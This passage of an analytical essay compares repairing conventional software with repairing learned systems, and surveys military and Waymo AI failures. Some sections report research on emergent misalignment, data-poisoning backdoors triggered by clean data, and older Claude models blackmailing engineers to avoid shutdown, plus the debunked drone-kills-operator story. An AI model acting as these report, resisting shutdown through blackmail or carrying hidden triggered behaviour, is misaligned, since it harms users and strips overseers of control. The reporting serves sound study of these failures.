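Developers can change some of the network's weights and see whether it labels the farm lorry better, without knowing which weights caused the error. Whether this counts as a repair depends on what else the change affects. For the Patriot's clock, engineers could work out what else a fix would affect before any battery loaded the new version.

### Changing a program

The Patriot Project Office made six software changes during the Gulf War. GAO does not list them individually, but it reports that crews had to shut a battery down for at least one to two hours to install each one, so a battery that received all six could not fire for at least six to 12 hours in total. Each shutdown also reset the clock to zero, so any of the installations would have restored the battery's tracking for about the next 20 hours, even if the change had nothing to do with the clock.

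To correct the clock, a programmer could list the instructions that converted the time and every instruction that used the result. An instruction outside that list, such as one that drew a symbol on the operator's screen, would work as before for every input, including untested ones. There are exceptions, since a slower routine can delay other parts of a real-time program, but testers could use the list to decide where to look.

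Programmers can still miss some of the places in the code that need correcting. According to Skeel, the Patriot's programmers did this when they first improved the clock conversion. Anyone who later suspected the mistake could search the program again and correct the remaining places.

Developers can copy a learned system's new weights to a thousand weapons as exactly as the Army copied its new program onto cassettes, but they have much more trouble working out what those weights will do.

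### One correction reaches every picture

Suppose the developers continue training the network on the picture of the lorry, which we can call $x$, using the same rule that trained it originally. Each step changes the loss on some other picture $x'$ by roughly

$$\Delta L(x')\approx-\eta\,\nabla L(x')\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

Here $\nabla L(x)$ is a list with one entry per weight, showing how the loss on $x$ changes with that weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The correction also helps with $x'$ if the total is positive and makes $x'$ worse if it is negative. It leaves $x'$ unaffected only if the total is zero, which is rare when nearly every picture uses the same several million weights.

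Suppose the correction lowers the network's loss on the lorry from 1.6 to 0.6, enough for the network to label it correctly. The same correction might raise the loss on a picture of a real launcher in similar mud by half as much, or 0.5. If the network gave "launcher" a probability of 0.9 for that picture before, it would now give about 0.55.

The formula is only accurate for small steps, but developers can run the new network on every labelled picture they have. They would notice that it had become worse at recognizing the muddy launcher and could add such pictures to the training data. They can't, however, get the assurance a programmer has about inputs nobody has tried.

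### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most thorough option is to collect more pictures, such as lorries in mud and snow, and train a new network from the beginning. Developers can then measure whether it makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose the old network got 500 of 10,000 test pictures wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong. If only 200 of the mistakes are the same, the new network has fixed 300 of the old mistakes and made 200 new ones. A crew that had learned where the old network was unreliable would have to learn this again for the new one.

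Fine-tuning takes less computation than full retraining because developers keep the existing weights and train them a little further on a small set of examples. The network usually keeps most of its abilities, but its behavior can also change on inputs very unlike those examples.

In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the time on a chosen set of questions. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The effect largely disappeared with a comparison set in which the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason. So a reviewer who looked only at the code would not have known which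 set was dangerous.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) recounts later work by Betley's group, which found that training on archaic names of birds could make certain models adopt the persona of someone from the 19th century. The paper also reports that clean data can bring out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to repair a model with good data. In one experiment on small language models, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers, and the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model trained only on those lists never answered in German. Adding clean lists brought the behaviour out, and the effect grew as the researchers added more of them to a fixed number of poisoned ones.

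The researchers propose a simple regression model as a possible explanation. The following version uses invented numbers. Let $a$ be the weight that training gives to the task and $b$ the weight it gives to the trigger, and suppose the task is three times as prominent in each example. If every example is poisoned, the network needs

$$3a+b=1$$

to reproduce the behaviour. Training usually favours small weights, and the smallest that satisfy this are $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. The trigger then has little effect on a different task, where only $b$ counts. Clean examples of the same task have no trigger and no German, so they require $3a=0$. That leaves $b=1$, and the trigger now works at full strength anywhere.

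Clean examples had the strongest effect when they matched the poisoned ones in task and format. A developer who distrusted a contractor's pictures and tried to dilute them with similar clean ones might make the problem worse. Removing the trigger from all the poisoned lists eliminated the effect, but a developer who could do that would already have found the backdoor. The result depends on someone having poisoned the data, and most flaws in classifiers have more ordinary causes.

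Repairs can also fail to carry over to other situations. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault in older Claude models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different situation from being threatened with a shutdown. Training on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow also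 helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well.

When the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not. This weakens the comparison between retraining and debugging, because a programmer normally repairs a fault by changing the faulty part, and the closest equivalent here worked worst.

A repair that works on one model may fail on another with a different training history, even if the developers use the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a developer's statement of how its model should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which statement the earlier documents had discussed.

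All of this evidence comes from language models, which have far more behaviour to disturb than a classifier with ten labels. A vehicle classifier can't take on a 19th-century persona, but it can get worse at recognising launchers, and the arithmetic above applies to it in full.

### Working around the weights

Developers can leave the network unchanged and add written code that restricts the weapon, for example by forbidding it to attack anything within 500 metres of a farm marked on its map. Testers can check such a rule like any other program, and it will protect the lorry whatever label the network gives it, provided that the map and the weapon's estimate of its position are right. But the rule will also protect a real launcher parked beside the barn. A rule like "do not attack farm lorries" would not help, because the weapon would need the faulty classifier to apply it.

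Developers can also go back to an earlier version of the network. The old weights are guaranteed to give the same answers to the same pictures as before, including the same mistakes. Going back therefore helps only if an update introduced the flaw. If every version has mislabelled muddy lorries, restoring an earlier one won't fix the problem.

The quickest option is to limit where and when people use the system, as Khlaaf proposes. This works only for conditions that people can recognise without the classifier, such as snow. The army also loses some of the capability it bought, and an enemy who learns of the limit will presumably wait for those conditions.

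### Waymo's school buses

Armed forces rarely publish details of their repairs. American carmakers must report theirs, so one of the fullest public records of repairs to a fielded system with learned parts comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

In 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing to let children on or off. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The filing does not specify which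 parts of the software are learned, though neural networks are commonly used for this kind of prediction.

As with the Patriot, a change in one part of the system had turned a harmless feature elsewhere into a fault. Waymo spotted the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers had identified the behaviour by the end of October. They changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way, and installed the new version on 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Reverting to the release before August would presumably have fixed the fault too, but it would also have undone any other improvements made since.

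Waymo's software update at first looked like an ordinary bug fix. The company believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new version, since the installation took 12 days.

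That excuse does not apply to what happened next. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that in early December the district offered Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for testing. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. The district's head of transport said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in total. Seven buses in a car park are a small sample, and they are very different from a street at eight in the morning, just as the Air Force's perfect conditions were very different from the sensor data on which its targeting program failed.

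At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

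In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted came after the company finished installing the fix (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry has not found that the repair failed. Waymo says it has further improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this statement and notes that the regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

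The fact that most incidents came after the November fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, and there have been about 35 school weeks since. If Waymo's cars met buses equally often throughout, the incident rate could have fallen by nearly three quarters even with a bare majority of incidents after the fix. But if the incidents stopped in March, as the lack of citations might suggest, only about 12 school weeks count, and the rate can have fallen by no more than about a quarter. In that case the November fix had little effect, and later changes must have stopped the incidents.

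Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the company changed their software to prevent it. In April and May 2026 they drove into closed sections of freeway in Arizona and California, in one case passing between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company kept the cars off freeways, began installing new software on 16 June and let them return from 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the latest recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, that nobody was hurt, and that the cars are off the freeways again while Waymo works on a remedy.

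Engineers can change a priority directly, at least if they wrote it down. Nobody can specify how to recognise a construction zone in all its forms, or a tank. Waymo has not published enough to show whether the repair succeeded on the priority and failed on the recognition.

Waymo's quickest remedy has been to restrict where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected water across a 40 mph road and slowed down, but drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. Waymo was still developing the permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

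### Patches that go wrong

People who think the difference is one of degree can reply that repairs to ordinary code are often flawed too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Zuoning Yin and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes to released versions of large operating systems and found that about 15 to 24 percent were incorrect. Among fixes for faults that depend on the timing of parallel operations, 39 percent were incorrect.

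AI has made the backlog of software repairs much longer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. As far as the ledger shows, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the total. Hurrying repairs also carries a risk. The Associated Press reported the same month that the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to patching, at a time when organisations were racing to close holes found by AI.

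The backlog comes mainly from a shortage of labour. Somebody has to read each report, write a change, test it and persuade users to install it, but none of that makes the individual change harder to reason about. The outage and the faulty fixes are better evidence against the code side, because in those cases engineers reasoned about a change and got it wrong.

When a change to older software causes trouble, programmers can compare the two versions line by line and remove only that change. If the fourth of the Patriot's six changes had proved harmful, they could in principle have taken it out and kept the fifth and sixth. In a learned system, each of six rounds of fine-tuning shifts most of the same weights, so it is harder to remove one round alone. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) that developers can sometimes remove a behaviour by subtracting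 the weight changes that produced it, with little loss elsewhere. However, developers only find out how much they have lost by testing the result.

### A fair test of a repair

An experiment could settle the dispute. Before the developers of the lorry classifier begin a repair, a separate team would collect two sets of pictures and keep them secret from the developers. One would contain new examples of the same mistake, with different lorries on different farms. The other would contain several thousand pictures that the old network labelled correctly, including plenty of launchers in mud. A good repair would correct most of the first set without causing errors in the second. If the new network still labelled all of 3,000 pictures from the second set correctly, the repair would probably have caused errors on fewer than one in 1,000 previously correct pictures of that sort.

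The secrecy matters more as repairs become easier to attempt. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train models to improve their scores on public benchmarks of failures such as deception. Suppose an AI tries 100 repairs that have no effect and scores each one on a 200-question benchmark where the average score is 50 percent. By luck alone, the best of the 100 would score about 59 percent. Developers should therefore choose their repair on one set of cases and test it once on another.

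As with diagnoses, one success would prove little, but if repair after repair succeeded, that would remove the most practical argument for a difference in kind. Waymo could start with the number of stopped school buses its cars met before and after 17 November 2025 and the number of those buses they passed, figures it presumably already has.

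## Failures of AI and autonomous systems in military use

Waymo has to report its cars' failures to a regulator, but armed forces keep no comparable public record of theirs. Outsiders know about the military failures of 2025 and 2026 mostly from anonymous officials, leaked videos and senators' letters. These accounts still often show roughly which part failed, and nearly every case has an older counterpart that did not involve AI.

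### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

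Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and drew the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

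Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". In the passage of CNN's story that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered how it was written. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* seems to misread this, since it credits the analyst with finding the mistake.

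The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had not responded when the news agency AFP reported the story, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Without the manifest, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread an entry, mixed up two ships, or overstated the significance of an item with both civilian and military uses.

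The learned component clearly failed here, if the sources are right. An investigator who has the analyst's original question could learn more by asking the same chatbot 100 times. If 90 of the answers were wrong, something in the documents reliably caused the error, whereas two wrong answers would mean that the analyst was unlucky and that asking twice would probably have exposed the problem.

The formatting probably did as much damage as the false conclusion. Officers assume that an analyst has weighed the sources in a standard intelligence report, and the second use of AI made an unchecked answer look like one. People also tend to trust chatbots too readily. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

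American intelligence made almost the same mistake without AI in 1993. The US government said a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships followed the ship, which could not dock for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The claim came from an intelligence service, whereas in 2026 one analyst using a chatbot was enough to get aircraft launched.

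### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later counted 157 dead. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

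The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target list from before the wall would therefore have been correct to include the building as part of the base.

Bloomberg reported in June that Central Command's investigation had ended in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. The most detailed public version of Bloomberg's findings is a forum post, *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), which reposts a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT. According to that summary, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the supposed naval site was a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare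 strikes, and the correction never reached commanders.

RT had an obvious interest in making the United States look bad. Still, the detail about the database is less damaging than the charge of deliberate murder that Iran's foreign minister made at the UN. It also fits Bloomberg's later report, in September, that officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists all four causes, but its headline mentions only AI, and the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything.

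Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The unpublished inquiry does not settle what role AI played.

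"Maven recommended it" could mean that a neural network labelled an image of the school as a military building, or that ordinary software retrieved an entry from the target database and put it on a list. Only the first would be a failure of a learned component, and the reports about the database make the second more likely.

Asking what would have prevented the strike, as Ladkin did for the Patriot, also points to the data. If the 2019 correction had reached the official database, neither a person nor a machine using it would have had reason to list the school. Planners working from the old entry without Maven would have attacked the same building unless somebody checked it. A check against a recent image might have saved the school, but reliance on AI could have made that check less likely, because a commander who believes the software has already compared the sources has less reason to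 order another look.

Speed may have made such checks less likely. Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If an analyst needed an hour to check a target against new images, 125 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Armed forces also usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance, so the planners may have had weeks to do this. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems mostly did what their programmers intended and that the people may have been unable to keep up.

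There were also fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026) reports that members of Congress accused the defense secretary of undermining this work.

The nearest older case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. The CIA had proposed a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but worked out its address wrongly from maps. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer who doubted the target telephoned colleagues, but the attack went ahead and killed three people. As apparently happened in Minab, someone on the American side had suspected or known the truth, but that information did not get through the process for approving targets.

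### Boats, aircraft and lost commands

Failures of autonomous craft get less attention because fewer people are hurt, but their causes are easier to identify. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China. It's not going well*, a Reuters report from August 2025, describes a US Navy test off California that July in which a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

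In a test a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain had to be rescued from the water. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

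The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on a third test, held that May. More than a dozen of about 30 boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected commands and shut down their engines as a precaution, leaving them adrift and a danger to other vessels. Anduril responded that tests are meant to expose such failures. That response has some merit, since the Navy found the problem before a war, whereas the Patriot's clock error was not found until wartime.

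The reported faults lie in the messages between programs that different companies had written. Engineers know how to trace such faults by comparing the records of commands sent and received. None of these accounts attributes the failures to a neural network, though the boats may well use learned software to recognise other vessels, and better recognition might have let the second boat steer round the first.

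In September 1997, the cruiser USS Yorktown was testing a system to run the ship with fewer sailors when someone entered a zero in a database field. The program divided by it, the error overloaded the ship's network, and the propulsion system failed. The Yorktown sat in the Atlantic off Virginia for about two and three-quarter hours.

Autonomous aircraft have failed in the same way. After a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, landed in California in December 1999, its mission-planning software gave it a taxi speed of 155 knots, and it ran off the taxiway. In August 2010 a Fire Scout drone helicopter lost its radio link and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept it from turning back as it should have. Both aircraft followed written instructions, so a system described as "autonomous" is not necessarily a learned one.

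### How often target-selection tools are wrong

In Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024), soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps said that human analysts identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. An officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

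The snow figure is the clearest public sign of distribution shift in a deployed military system, though Manson gives neither the number of pictures nor how the soldiers chose them. Those figures are also more than two years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. They measure how many tanks Maven recognised, and they do not show how often it labelled a farm lorry as a tank. Two different quantities are involved:

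$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real targets flagged}}{\text{all real targets}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{real targets flagged}}{\text{everything flagged}}$$

A commander who fears missing an enemy needs to know the recall. For a farmer the precision matters more.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A manual check of several hundred names found that about 90 percent had been marked correctly. Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

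If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, nearly all of them not militants, so the people listed by mistake were only about 0.16 percent of the non-militants. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of about one in 600, even though one name in ten on the list was wrong.

Some of these errors came from the people who prepared the data. One officer told Abraham that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers. This is the same mistake as marking lorries as launchers, and a careful reviewer could have found it in the training data. Other errors seem to have come from resemblance, since the system flagged some people because they shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had belonged to one. The 20-second check was too weak to catch either kind of error.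 The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado in 2003 had also trusted a machine's label, but that label came from written rules.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. That six officers agreed on so many details is good evidence that something like Lavender existed and that officers relied on it. The 90 percent figure is less well supported, because nobody outside the army has seen the sample or knows what the checkers counted as a correct name.

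### What Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about

On 26 February 2026, two days before the war began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's talks with the Pentagon. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use its Claude models for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on making the systems more reliable.

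The Pentagon hardly disputed the point about reliability. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But it insisted on a contract that let it use the models for any lawful purpose, arguing that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use them. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

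The court cases have concerned that designation rather than the models. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

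Amodei's claim deserves some weight because companies seldom volunteer that their product is not good enough for a large customer. However, it is weak evidence about the image recognisers inside munitions, which do a different job from language models like Claude, and it gives no error rate for them. The Chinese ship is a better test of the claim because it involved a chatbot. A person had read the chatbot's answer before it did any harm, and it took several more people to stop it.

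The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the command, told a conference in May that troops had to be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations. He thought that AI might be able to determine what to hit, but that people had to be confident it would use violence only where they intended. The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship worked in a part of Bradley's command, though the public did not learn of it until September.

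### Congress asks for an inquiry

On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN's story, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The 20-second checks and the 45 seconds per target illustrate their concern, because a person without time to look at the evidence can do little more than sign off on a strike.

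Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the leading Democrats on the committees overseeing intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate Minab and the Chinese ship, and to find out whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. They also described the Pentagon's treatment of an unnamed AI company, plainly Anthropic, as "harassment".

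The letter refers to "public reports" of a targeting platform that relied on outdated map data, and the senators offered no evidence of their own. It has nonetheless been quoted as if it confirmed that AI caused the Minab strike. As they describe it, the fault was in the data, which Bloomberg's sources also said.

The senators made their request while several others were still unanswered. In July, lawmakers demanded the Minab findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which she complained that the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI companies for work on classified systems and had disclosed almost nothing about the terms. In June, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency announced a review of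 the war as a whole (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*).

### Two stories to leave out

Two of the most repeated examples of military AI failure never happened, as far as anyone can show.

In an old story, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It works perfectly on the test pictures but fails in the field, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, which differ on details such as which pictures were sunny, and found no original report. Branwen suspects that the story grew out of a question somebody asked in the 1960s at a talk about real research on finding tanks in aerial photographs.

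Neural networks can learn shortcuts that don't hold outside their training data. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that a network could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so knowing the hospital helped a network guess the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from a hospital they had not seen in training.

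The other story dates from May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade an attack, it killed the operator, and when it was taught not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News sites around the world reported this as a test. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. In DefenseScoop, Scharre recalled thinking that it was an interesting story and then asking, "what actually happened?"

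Nothing of the kind had happened, but the behaviour is not absurd. The simulated speedboat that collected bonuses and never finished its race did something similar when its program was actually run, though no weapons were involved.

### Sorting the incidents

The table sorts the cases by the part that failed. Most cases belong in more than one column, and each entry is a judgement based on public accounts.

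| Case | Learned component | Ordinary software fault | Bad data | Human or organisational failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes, a false answer from a chatbot | No sign | Unknown | Yes, the report circulated unchecked |
| Minab school, 2026 | Unresolved | Possibly, in databases that were not linked | Yes, probably the main cause | Yes, a correction from 2019 went nowhere |
| Drone boats adrift, May 2025 | No sign | Yes, boats rejected commands | Unknown | Unknown |
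| Capsized support boat, 2025 | No sign | Yes, according to one source | No sign | Yes, according to the same source |
| Drone boat collision, July 2025 | No sign | Yes, according to one source | No sign | Yes, according to the same source |
| Maven in snow, reported 2024 | Yes | No sign | Possibly, too few snowy pictures | None reported |
| Lavender, reported 2024 | Yes, but the army denies using AI this way | No sign | Yes, loose labels in training | Yes, checks of about 20 seconds |

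No entry is based on a published official finding. The Minab inquiry is secret, and the review closest to the subject is classified. That review, listed by the DoD Inspector General, is a joint evaluation of how the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon had integrated Maven. It is dated 10 February 2026, less than three weeks before the war.

The Pentagon is more open about successes than about failures. In May a general told a Senate hearing that an AI tool had been helping aircraft avoid Iranian threats since the first day of the war, and *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) attributes the claim to him by name. The incident with the Chinese ship became public only months after it happened, through anonymous sources.

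Leaks also distort the record because they favour dramatic failures, such as a near-war with China or a boat jumping over another on video. If a classifier mislabels a lorry and the operator ignores the label, there is no story to leak. If the operator believes the label and the lorry is destroyed, the army may record it as a destroyed launcher. That would make learned failures look rarer than they are. On the other hand, reporters are more interested in stories that involve AI, and an official may prefer to blame software for a decision that a person made, so some failures in the first column may belong in the last.
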